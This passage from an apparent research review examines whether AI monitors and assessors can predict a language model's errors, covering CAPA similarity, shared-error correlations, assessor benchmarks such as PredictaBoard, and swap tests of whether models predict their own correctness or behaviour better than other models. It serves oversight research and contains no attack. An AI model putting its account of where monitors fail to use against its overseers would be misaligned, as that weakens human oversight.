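*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of sharing in one measure. An earlier measure, error consistency, is based on how often two models are both right or both wrong, minus the rate expected from their accuracies. It rates two models as perfectly alike if they get every question wrong, even when they give different wrong answers. It also counts only each model's top choice, so a model split 49 to 51 between two options appears to disagree completely with one split 51 to 49.

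Their replacement, CAPA, uses the probability that each model gives to every option:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew one according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option and n is the number of options. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they agree completely.

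Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five accuracy bands and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. On two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, more accurate models had higher CAPA, a measure of similarity between models. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers concluded that question difficulty wasn't a significant factor in the trend.

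That check doesn't settle the matter, because a mix of easy and hard questions itself raises agreement. CAPA calculates expected agreement as if each model's correct answers fell on questions at random. In the two-level test from the previous section, two equally able models each get 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right. If every question has four options, and the models have no shared gaps or misconceptions and pick wrong options at random, their CAPA is still 0.20.

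This figure also depends on the models' ability. Two models three units weaker than the original pair on the Rasch scale would get 17% right and have a CAPA of 0.04, because they would miss most of the easy questions as well. Two models one unit stronger than the original pair would get 75% right and have a CAPA of 0.14. Question difficulty alone can therefore make similarity rise from weak to middling models, and on an easier test it could make similarity fall. Goel and colleagues' trend may still reflect shared misconceptions, but to show this they would need to compare it with a fitted item response model's predictions at each level of accuracy.

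Ability also affects how models fail as judges. In RewardBench, a judge chooses the better of two replies, so two judges that are both wrong have given the same answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation between leading and open models was only 0.07. It should have been higher if the same comparisons were hard for every judge. Open models' results would therefore have been a poor difficulty baseline for a leading model on this test.

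Model family matters somewhat more in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana's *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026). They trained small classifiers on the hidden states of 15 open models to judge whether claims were true. With one type of classifier, the error correlation on false claims averaged 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. The paper also gives a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim.

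### Using one model's errors to predict another's

A correlation between different models' errors matters for monitoring only if it helps find those errors. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied questions that depend on a term's special meaning, defined elsewhere in a document. For instance, a contract might define "Trademarks" as only the names on an attached list. Without the definition, models tend to assume the usual meaning and answer wrongly.

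On questions about invented workplace vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 78% of those that GPT-6 Astra missed, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. A crude monitor of GPT-6 Astra could give a low score to every question DeepSeek missed. Based on the two models' error rates, this monitor would have an AUROC of about 0.80. Across all their question sets, Wu and Xiao report AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.89 for monitors that use one leading model's errors to predict another's.

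For comparison, a single other model's results gave an AUROC of 0.69 in the two-level example, where the models shared only the difficulty of the questions. In their other experiment, Wu and Xiao gave the answer key to Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and ranked questions by how little probability it assigned to the correct option. This score predicted GPT-6 Astra's errors on the invented vocabularies with an AUROC of 0.81, about as well as DeepSeek's errors did. The score also worked on words with their usual meanings, and they conclude that it reflects general difficulty. Because it requires the answer key, it can be used to select hard test questions but not to monitor answers in use.

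The experiment also makes shared failure unusually likely, because all the models lacked the same definition and had learned the same everyday meanings of the words.

Correlations are even higher in forecasting, but they are easy to misread. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and they stayed about as high after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise.

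The calculation subtracts the same outcome from both forecasts, which by itself makes their errors correlate. Suppose that half of the events happen and two forecasters each pick a number between 0 and 1 at random, without reading the question. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast has a variance of 1/12, so their errors have a correlation of (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75. That is within the range that Spiro reports. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared tendency.

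### What response tables leave open

Several of the error correlations above are close to the 0.375 that difficulty alone produced in the two-level test. Comparing pairs of models on the same questions is more informative, provided the models are similarly accurate. Tieman and Markou, and Gorbett and colleagues, found real but fairly small differences this way.

Reducing a model's answers to right and wrong also discards some of the evidence about that particular model. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) modeled which option each of 189 language models would choose on 31,554 multiple-choice questions. The models' choices among the wrong options were enough to recover their abilities. A monitor that has seen the target's actual answers could therefore learn more about it than one that has seen only whether each answer was right.

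The small improvement from 0.27 to 0.24 in Wang and colleagues' fit also allows for large gaps between equally able models on some questions. Suppose that such models have the same chance of success on 70% of questions. On each of the other 30%, half of the models have a 50% chance and half have a 10% chance, and the Rasch model gives them all 30%. Knowing which models are strong on which questions would lower the average log loss by only 0.03.

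The gaps could also be rarer and more severe. Suppose each model always misses ten of the 800 questions, although its ability and their difficulty imply a 90% chance of success. Each of these failures adds −ln(0.1), or 2.3, to the total log loss, so a formula that predicted all ten with certainty would again lower the average by 0.03. If the other models' results couldn't be used to predict which ten questions a model misses, the masked fit would show no improvement. Wang and colleagues also ran each model only once per question, so these consistent failures could be mistaken for chance errors.

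## Predicting success from the question alone in assessor studies

An assessor has to work from the text of the question and the results of earlier tests, because a monitor in use receives questions that no model has answered. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) introduced the idea in *Training on the Test Set*. They proposed that every deployed AI system should come with its own assessor, arguing that users can't tell from benchmark averages how a system will do on a particular new problem. Developers train the assessor, but not the target system, on the target's test results, so this doesn't break the rule against training a model on the questions used to test it.

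The assessor, R̂(r | π, μ), estimates the probability of result r when a system with profile π is given problem μ. The profile can be a name, a size or a list of past results, and an assessor for a single system doesn't need one.

### How developers train an assessor

Developers first run the target on questions that were not in its training data and mark the answers. They then turn each question into a list of numbers. Often this is an embedding, which a separate language model produces in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Simpler methods count words or note whether the text contains digits. Next, the developers fit a classifier h by choosing the settings φ that minimize

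Σ_i loss(h_φ(f(q_i)), z_i)

Here f(q_i) is the list of numbers for question i, and z_i is 1 if the target was right and 0 if it was wrong. The loss, such as log loss, measures how far the predicted probability was from the result. The developers use a second batch of questions to pick the best of several classifiers and a third to measure its AUROC.

One assessor can also cover several target models. Its input then includes a description of the target, and the sum runs over every model-question pair. All results on a given question must stay in the same data split. Otherwise, the assessor could memorize from the training data that one model failed a question and use that to predict another model's failure on the same question in the test data.

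### Rejecting questions before a large model runs

The first assessors for language models were meant to save money. In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) predicted whether a model would correctly reformat spreadsheet entries, for example by converting dates to a standard format. The target models were 22 Google models with between 2 million and 128 billion parameters, and four GPT-3 models. The assessor, a set of 100 decision trees, received 54 yes-or-no facts about each piece of text in the prompt, such as whether it contained a dot or started with a digit, along with the target model's size and other details.

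The assessor had an AUROC of 0.916 on GPT-3's answers, compared with 0.929 for the probability GPT-3 gave to its own output. The difference was 0.007 for the smallest GPT-3 model and 0.027 for the largest. GPT-3's probability also depends on its answer, which the assessor is not given.

Zhou and colleagues then tried rejecting every question that the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This removed about 22% of the questions and 46% of GPT-3's failures, but also 226 correct answers, about 4% of the rejected questions. The assessor was therefore overconfident that GPT-3 would fail on the rejected questions, though the rule still saved a lot of computing.

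The study has no difficulty-only baseline, but one of its comparisons comes close. The assessor's AUROC was about 0.87 without the target's name or size and between 0.91 and 0.92 with either one, so information about the target clearly helped. However, these figures pool the results of all the models, some of which almost always failed. AUROC on pooled results often compares a right answer from a strong model with a wrong answer from a weak one, so an assessor scores higher just by knowing which model is stronger.

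The two-level test shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the pool contains the usual target, which succeeds on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and a model three units weaker on the Rasch scale, which succeeds on 31% and 2%. An assessor that uses only difficulty has a pooled AUROC of 0.74, while one that also uses each model's overall ability has 0.85. For either model on its own, the two assessors have the same AUROC.

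Adding the model's family to the inputs made little difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models mostly solved the same questions, or that the assessor failed to detect the differences between the models.

Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested assessors on more than 100 tasks from BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests for language models. According to *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025), their assessors predicted success better than the models' own confidence did and worked across model sizes. That summary reports no baseline based on difficulty alone. With so many tasks, an assessor can do well by identifying the task and using the rate at which models usually succeed on it. If a model were equally confident on every task, its confidence would predict success less well than such an assessor, even if the assessor had learned nothing specific to that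 model.

### Predicting a new model from 100 answers

Training an assessor for one model takes thousands of that model's marked answers, and companies release new models faster than most users can test them. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, tried to reduce the requirement to about 100 answers. They trained a general assessor on the results of earlier models. They then ran each new model on only 100 reference questions and gave the assessor a list of which ones it got right and wrong, along with the features of the question to be predicted.

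In many of the tests, those features measured how similar the new question was to each reference question. This lets the assessor detect knowledge specific to the target model. If the target missed the reference questions about chemistry, the assessor can lower its prediction of success on a new chemistry question.

The researchers used two collections of results. One covered 30 models from several companies on 4,285 questions, and the other covered 14 OpenAI models, up to an early 2024 version of GPT-4, on 37,529 reasoning questions. They made the models used to test the assessor as different as possible from the ones it learned from. In the OpenAI collection, the assessor learned from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models and had to predict whether GPT-4 would answer correctly.

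One baseline was close to a difficulty-only baseline because it was trained on the earlier models' pooled results and used only the question's features, with no information about the new model. Another used only the new model's answers to the reference questions. When the test questions were of the same kinds as the training questions, the general assessor almost always matched or beat both baselines. An assessor trained on thousands of the new model's own answers always did better than the general assessor, but usually not by much.

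Pacchiardi and colleagues calculated AUROC for each target separately, so the gain can't come from knowing that one model is stronger than another. The information about the target must have changed how the assessor ranked the questions. But this doesn't show that the assessor learned anything specific to that target. An assessor trained on GPT-4's answers might have learned which questions strong models tend to get wrong, which a baseline built from weaker models can miss. The study didn't test whether answers from another equally strong model would have worked as well. The baseline is also weaker than one built from other models' actual results on the test questions, because it has to estimate difficulty from text.

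Reference questions chosen at random worked about as well as those chosen by more elaborate methods. A random sample of 100 questions gives a fair estimate of a model's overall strength but contains few questions on any one subject, so it is less likely that the assessor was detecting narrow gaps in the model's knowledge.

The researchers tested the assessors on unfamiliar material by holding out whole kinds of task, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning. Predictions generally got worse, and on some of these tasks even the assessor trained on the target's own record did poorly. On four of the seven held-out sets, at least one of the two baselines beat the general assessor. On arithmetic, a version with randomly chosen reference questions had an AUROC below 0.4 in at least one case, so it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not.

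Pacchiardi and colleagues take the poor results as a sign that language models may be inherently hard to predict. But Wang and colleagues saw a similar collapse in performance when they predicted question difficulty itself on unfamiliar categories. An assessor can therefore fail on a new kind of task because it no longer predicts which questions are hard.

### PredictaBoard

Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) introduced *PredictaBoard*, a common benchmark for assessors. They collected the results of 41 models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For each model they trained 12 simple assessors, pairing each of four ways of turning text into numbers with each of three classifiers. The rules allow an assessor to use the model's hidden states but not its answers, though none of these 492 assessors used the hidden states.

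Most of the 492 model-assessor pairs performed close to chance, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7. Results were worse when the researchers transferred the assessors to Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. They also fine-tuned small language models as assessors, but these didn't do as well.

PredictaBoard also measures how much of a test an operator could give the target while keeping errors below a chosen limit. In the two-level test, a difficulty-only monitor would let the operator accept the easy half with an error rate of 10%, so tracking difficulty improves the score on this measure, as it does on AUROC. For the real assessors, the share of acceptable questions was near zero when the limit was below 5%.

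Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the assessors with random scores and with a constant guess of the target's accuracy, neither of which reflects difficulty. They could have built a difficulty-only baseline from their data, using the other 40 models' success rate on each MMLU-Pro question. They also didn't test how well an assessor trained on one model predicts another model's success, so it is unclear whether training on the target's own record helped. An AUROC of 0.7 could easily be lower than the difficulty-only baseline would score, which would mean the assessors don't yet fully capture difficulty.

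The best pair, GPT-4o and a classifier based on embeddings, made the kind of errors that an assessor tracking only difficulty would make. The five questions the assessor scored highest among those GPT-4o got wrong were short and came from several subjects, and many seemed straightforward. The five it scored lowest among those GPT-4o got right were long, and many were about law or engineering. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o was at fault and the assessor's estimates were reasonable. Errors in the answer key could also explain some of these cases.

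Assessors achieved high AUROCs only for accurate models. For weak models, assessors given richer descriptions of the question often did worse than a constant guess. Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the assessor learns accidents of the training data. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions would explain this well, since they follow no pattern that an assessor could learn.

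### Rating what a question demands

In the general-scales work by Zhou and colleagues, the assessor receives not an embedding but the ratings described earlier of how much a question demands on each of 18 dimensions, plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. Eleven of the dimensions are broad abilities such as logical reasoning, five are large branches of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual the question is and how much work it bundles together. The team rated about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, according to Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*.

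The researchers also use these ratings to profile each target. For every dimension, they plot the target's success rate against the level of demand and summarize the curve as an ability score. One can then predict a result by comparing the target's abilities with the question's demands. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. A system with abilities (1, 4, 2, 2) would meet every demand, although its scores add up to the same total. In practice, a trained assessor predicts better than this direct comparison.

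Profiles can therefore represent one kind of model-specific knowledge, and the 15 models in the study differed in more than overall strength. Knowledge scores mostly followed model size. Models trained to reason at length did better on quantitative and logical reasoning and, more surprisingly, on understanding other minds. A small reasoning model and a large ordinary one could have similar accuracy but fail on different questions. Such differences gave only a slight gain in Wang and colleagues' newer set of 26 models, so the size of the differences probably depends on which models are in the set.

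The scales are too coarse to detect narrow gaps in a model's knowledge. A model that knows little about musical theatre but is otherwise well informed about the arts would get an ordinary score for the arts, so the assessor would have no basis for predicting failure on a question about Lloyd Webber.

Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) report that assessors using the ratings beat both embedding-based assessors and fine-tuned language models, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. This is the best evidence so far that assessors can work on unfamiliar material. But the other methods also learn from the target's results, so the comparison tests ways of describing the question and doesn't show how much of the success came from the target's profile. Better ratings could improve predictions on new tasks just by giving better estimates of difficulty. Comparing the assessor with one that has the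 same ratings but learns only from other models' results would isolate the profile's contribution, as would comparing it with those models' success rates on the test questions.

### What the training loss rewards

An assessor trained only on one target's answers need not be specific to that target. The training data contain one mark per question, and a mark doesn't show whether the target failed because the question was hard for everyone or because of a gap in its own knowledge. A prediction lowers the loss by the same amount whether it is based on general difficulty or on the target's own gaps, so training favors whatever explains the most marks.

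Models A and B from the section on item response theory give an idea of the proportions. They are equally strong, but among the hard questions A is weak on theatre and B on history. Three assessors trained on A's record would do as follows:

| What the assessor has learned | Log loss on A | AUROC on A | AUROC on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's overall accuracy | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Which questions are hard | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
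| Which questions are hard, and A's weakness in theatre | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Learning question difficulty lowers the loss by 0.21, and learning A's own pattern lowers it by a further 0.05. About 80% of the possible improvement therefore comes from difficulty, even though A's weakness covers a quarter of the test. Wang and colleagues similarly found only a slight gain from the terms for particular models.

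Narrow gaps are also harder to learn because few questions test them. Suppose A's record has 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones, and only 20 of the hard ones are about theatre. A answers about 900 of the easy questions and 300 of the hard ones correctly, so the difference is clear. On theatre, where its success rate is 10%, A gets about 2 out of 20 right. Its average rate on hard questions would give 6, with a standard deviation of about 2, so the low score could still be chance. Many classifiers, including PredictaBoard's logistic regressions, also penalize large weights, which shrinks effects estimated from so few questions.

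Training an assessor on several models at once strengthens its bias toward question difficulty. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their general assessor on 18 models from different companies, so each question had 18 graded answers that carried information about its difficulty, but only one that carried information about any given model. An assessor that gets no description of the model it is judging minimizes its loss by predicting the models' average success rate on each question, as a difficulty-only monitor does.

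An assessor can still learn a target's own gaps, given enough data and features that reveal them. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* describes an ideal assessor whose only remaining errors come from randomness in the target, which is the third one in the table. But a good score on A isn't enough to identify such an assessor, since another might gain 0.05 by estimating difficulty better. The last column shows the difference when the two better assessors are applied to B, an equally strong model. The one that estimates only difficulty keeps its AUROC of 0.81, while the one that has learned A's weakness drops from 0.86 to 0.76.

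## Experiments that swap which model does the predicting

If a model has private information about what it knows, it should predict its own successes better than another model can. To test this, researchers train both model A and model B on A's graded answers to a set of questions, then have each predict which new questions A will answer correctly. If A predicts more accurately, that suggests its network contains useful information that B's lacks.

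One of the models may simply be better at predicting, so careful studies also run the test in the other direction, with both models predicting B. If S(A→B) is the AUROC that model A gets when it predicts model B, then

own-model advantage = ½ × [S(A→A) − S(B→A) + S(B→B) − S(A→B)]

If one model is the better predictor by the same margin on both targets, that margin cancels out.

### A small advantage in the first test

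Kadavath and colleagues ran this test in 2022 to find out whether their predictors had learned self-knowledge or only question difficulty. They used questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. One model had trained on four passes through a high-quality collection of text. The other had seen that collection once, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

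The researchers first trained each model to predict its own success from its own record, then compared predictions on the 650 questions that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did. A's average predicted chance of success was 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on those only B got right. B's averages were 48% on its own successes and 41% on A's. A shared sense of difficulty would have moved both models' predictions in the same direction, so each model had learned something specific to its own performance. But the two were trained on different records, and another model trained on A's record might have predicted A's success just as well.

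The swap removes that explanation. Both models had an AUROC of 0.863 when the target was A. When the target was B, B had 0.872 and A had 0.846. Averaged over the two targets, the own-model advantage is about 0.013. The results were similar on only the questions where the two models differed, and the researchers called the findings mixed but encouraging.

### Using another model's probabilities

Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, did not use the target's record. They had GPT-4 answer questions from 12 datasets and gave the same questions to Llama 2 70B, an open model. They used the probability that Llama 2 assigned to its own answer as the confidence score for GPT-4's answer, even if the two answers differed.

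The paper's main measure, AUC, is the average accuracy of a system that answers a growing share of the questions, starting with those that have the highest confidence scores, which differs from AUROC. Random scores would give an AUC of 73.5%, GPT-4's overall accuracy. GPT-4's stated confidence gave 80.5%, and Llama 2's probabilities gave 82.1%. Replacing stated confidence with Llama 2's probabilities raised AUROC only from 0.646 to 0.657. Stated confidence was also easy to beat, because GPT-4 reported exactly 0.9 for half of the questions.

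Llama 2 had no access to GPT-4's answers or past results, so its probabilities could predict GPT-4's errors only through the difficulty of the questions. Shrivastava and colleagues similarly explain that Llama 2 can recognize hard questions even when it can't answer them. GPT-4's successes correlated more strongly with those of Llama 2 70B (0.39) than with those of Llama 2 13B (0.19), and the 70B model was also the better source of confidence scores.

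The same probabilities predicted Llama 2's own correctness with an AUROC of 0.738, about 0.08 higher than for GPT-4's. Some of that difference may come from information private to Llama 2, but the comparison doesn't show how much, because GPT-4 is stronger and fails on different questions, and nobody had adapted Llama 2's scores to it.

A later paper, *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), scores an answer by how improbable its wording is under a second model. Because the score depends on the answer, a good score no longer reflects question difficulty alone.

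### Llama and Qwen predicting each other

Xiao and colleagues ran the largest set of swap tests on correctness. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on each model's own MMLU records and on the other's. The two models have the same number of layers and the same width, so the training method should suit both about equally.

Without seeing any answers, Llama predicted with 77.6% accuracy which MMLU questions it would get right, and Qwen predicted this for Llama with 78.2% accuracy. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little private information about their own correctness. But Llama gets 78.3% of the questions right, so always predicting "right" would have done as well as either model. When the two models predicted Qwen's results, Qwen was 83.1% accurate and Llama was 82.8% accurate, and Qwen gets 83.5% of the questions right. These accuracies therefore can't show whether the models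 have private information.

The AUROCs are more informative, because a predictor that always answered "right" would score 0.5. The table gives them for the tests in which the predictor was given only the question.

| Pair of models | Target | Target predicts itself | Other model predicts it | Own-model advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues' A and B | A | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.013 |
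| | B | 0.872 | 0.846 | |
| Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B | Llama | 0.747 | 0.753 | 0.013 |
| | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.732 | |
| Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | Llama | 0.728 | 0.703 | 0.009 |
| | Qwen | 0.730 | 0.737 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.005 |
| | Qwen3 | 0.756 | 0.714 | |

All four advantages are positive, but they are no larger than the noise. Qwen2.5-7B's prediction of itself appears twice in the table, with AUROCs of 0.730 and 0.719 for what seems to be the same set-up. Each of Xiao and colleagues' AUROCs also has a sampling error of roughly 0.01, given about 3,500 test questions. The results make a large private advantage unlikely under this kind of training, but they are too noisy to show whether there is a small one.

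The advantage turned negative when the predictors could also read the target's response. Qwen then predicted Llama's correctness with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama itself scored 0.788. On Qwen's responses, Qwen scored 0.838 and Llama 0.784. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers. That explains why Qwen did better on both targets, but not why its lead was larger on Llama's responses (0.087) than on its own (0.054). A likely reason is that a model is bad at catching mistakes it would make itself, as in the earlier example of a monitor that would also have answered James Monroe.

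Tests on untrained models fit this explanation. Among five small models, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for every target, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.84, and it scored lowest when predicting itself.

### Training on eight models' records

If a model has no special advantage in predicting its own correctness, one predictor could learn from many models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and told it which model had written each response. They call the result a generalized correctness model. For comparison, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each model's record.

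The combined predictor had a higher AUROC than the separate predictors for all eight targets on MMLU, averaging 0.866 compared with 0.825. One of the targets was Qwen3-8B itself. When trained only on its own record, it predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.835, and adding the other seven models' records raised this to 0.867.

Part of the gain came from longer training, since the combined predictor went through about eight times as many examples as each separate one. When the researchers trained both kinds until they stopped improving, the gap for Llama 3.1 8B shrank from 0.033 to 0.018. The rest is probably due to the other models' records. Each adds another set of answers to the same questions, marked right or wrong, which helps the predictor learn what is hard for language models and recognize wrong answers.

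The combined predictor also worked on models whose records it had never seen. For Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, it had an AUROC of 0.876, while a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record had 0.853. For Qwen3-32B, the two scored 0.877 and 0.876. Any model-specific information in Phi-3-mini's record therefore helped prediction less than the records of eight other models did. However, these predictors read the full response, so much of what transferred may have been the ability to grade answers.

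Calibration transferred less well to a new dataset. The predictor trained on MMLU had a calibration error of 0.105 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.023 for one trained on TriviaQA. But their AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.896 and 0.895, so the two ranked examples about equally well, and only the level of the MMLU-trained predictor's scores was off. Adjusting that level with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the calibration error to 0.031.

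### Question, answer and phrasing

Xiao and colleagues also trained versions of their predictors that saw less of the response. The AUROCs were as follows:

| What the predictor sees | Trained on one model's record | Trained on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The predictor trained on eight records scored 0.390 above guessing. The question alone accounts for 0.281 of this, or 72%. Adding the chosen letter accounts for 18%, and adding the full response for the last 10%. For the predictor trained on one record, the shares are 66%, 21% and 13%. These shares depend on the order in which the researchers added the inputs. For example, a long and hesitant response also shows that a question is hard, so a predictor that saw only responses would achieve some of the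 improvement attributed here to the question.

The question's share is an upper limit on what difficulty contributes, because a predictor can also learn from the question that the target is weak in, say, law. Difficulty probably makes up most of that share, since adding seven other models' records raised the question-only AUROC by 0.046, even though those records contain no direct information about the target's weaknesses. Longer training may again account for part of that gain. The researchers marked all eight models on the same test questions, so they could have measured difficulty directly from the other seven models' success rate on each question, but they don't report this difficulty-only baseline.

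To find out how much the predictor relied on the target's identity, they removed the target's name from the predictor's input. They used the version that receives only the question and the chosen letter, so the predictor couldn't identify the target by its writing style. Accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.763, while AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847.

The predictor can use a target's name to infer how strong the target is overall and where it is unusually strong or weak. Information about overall strength changes how many scores cross the line between "wrong" and "right", and therefore the accuracy, but it hardly affects the order of the scores, which determines AUROC. The fall in AUROC is therefore the better guide to model-specific knowledge, and it was only 0.005. In the earlier example of a model that was weak in musical theatre, which made up a quarter of the test, detecting the weakness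 raised AUROC by 0.05.

The cause of the larger fall in accuracy is less certain. If the predictor's estimate of the target model's strength had become less accurate, its calibration should have worsened too, but the calibration error stayed at 0.034.

Even the 0.005 difference may not reflect what the target knows, because a name can also reveal habits, such as Llama-3.2-1B's tendency to answer "A". However, the test measures only what this predictor had learned to do with a name, and narrow gaps would have been hard to learn from records of about 10,000 marks each. A version that showed the predictor only the question would have been a cleaner test, because the name is less useful to a predictor that can grade the chosen letter.

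### Predicting behavior instead of correctness

Swap tests have produced much larger advantages when models predict what they will do than when they predict whether they will be right. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their responses to hypothetical prompts. In a typical question, the model was given the start of a sentence and had to predict the second character of its own continuation. In others, it had to predict whether it would reply with an even number or choose the option that brought in more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

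Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common response. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time on new kinds of prompts, while GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. On average, each model predicted itself better than the other model did by about 15 percentage points. Because this advantage appears in both directions, neither model's general ability can explain it. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, even with more data.

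Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without retraining it to predict itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating facts it had learned about its old behavior.

The researchers suggest that the model works out its response internally and then reads off the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, such as predicting the main character's name in a story they would write. Models also lost their advantage in predicting their own behavior when asked whether a hint or a challenge from the user would change their answer. Llama correctly predicted whether it would give in to such pressure 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behavior 76.5% of the time.

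*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models with different training data may predict each other poorly even if neither can introspect. This objection matters less for monitoring than for claims about introspection, because an outside model would be at a disadvantage whether or not the model it monitors can introspect.

A model that can predict its own answer must still judge whether that answer is right. If it could recognize that its predicted answer, "James Monroe", was wrong, it would probably have given a different one. Predicting its own responses could help in another way, by letting the model estimate whether one answer clearly dominates or several are competing. Binder and colleagues propose that models might use a similar mechanism to predict their own correctness. Their calibration test gives this some support, since the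 trained models could estimate how often they would give each of several responses, although their training data contained only the most likely one.

### Conflicting results on hints and prompt edits

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found an own-model advantage in predicting the effect of hints. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to MMLU questions and trained models to predict whether removing it would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and to what. After the same training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B did so 58.1% of the time. In another experiment, models described what activates particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. The older Llama 3 8B performed as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, while Qwen3-8B did worse. A model that closely resembles the target may therefore have nearly the same access as the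 target itself, in which case swapping the two would show no own-model advantage.

Two studies from August 2026 suggest the opposite. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied models' odd behavior on realistic prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the output of a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after an edit that renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers collected thousands of prompt edits and trained models to tell which ones changed a model's behavior.

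In the swap test, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained to predict both themselves and the other model, using 23,944 examples per target, and then tested on about 1,400 to 1,500 new ones. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. All four trained predictors came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that had no training on the targets and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit. This suggests that the training mostly taught them what any capable reader could infer from the text.

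*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) reports similar results when models predicted how often an edit would change their answers. Qwen could predict Llama better than Llama predicted itself, but a comparison of Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B did show an advantage for self-prediction.

Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair of models as Li and colleagues and aren't sure why the results differ. They suggest that private access may be fragile, or that a model must first learn the target's general tendencies, which takes more data when the behaviors are varied. Response length may also matter. Li and colleagues' models had to predict a single multiple-choice letter, which a network might work out internally, whereas Karvonen and colleagues' edits affected whole replies.

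The same difference could help explain the results on correctness. TriviaQA answers are a few words long, while the MMLU responses in Xiao and colleagues' tests averaged 198 tokens, and some of those on mathematics exceeded 1,000. A model can't preview a long calculation before writing it out, so it may have had less private information to use on MMLU.

Swapping the explanation instead of the predictor gives more support for private access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave third models an explanation of a target model's answer and had them predict the target's behavior. The target's own explanations improved these predictions more than explanations from another model that had given the same answer.

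### What equal scores can mean

If models A and B predict equally well whether A will answer correctly, the simplest explanation is that A has no private signal. But if the two models tend to fail on the same questions, B's private signal may substitute for A's, as it can for a peer probe.

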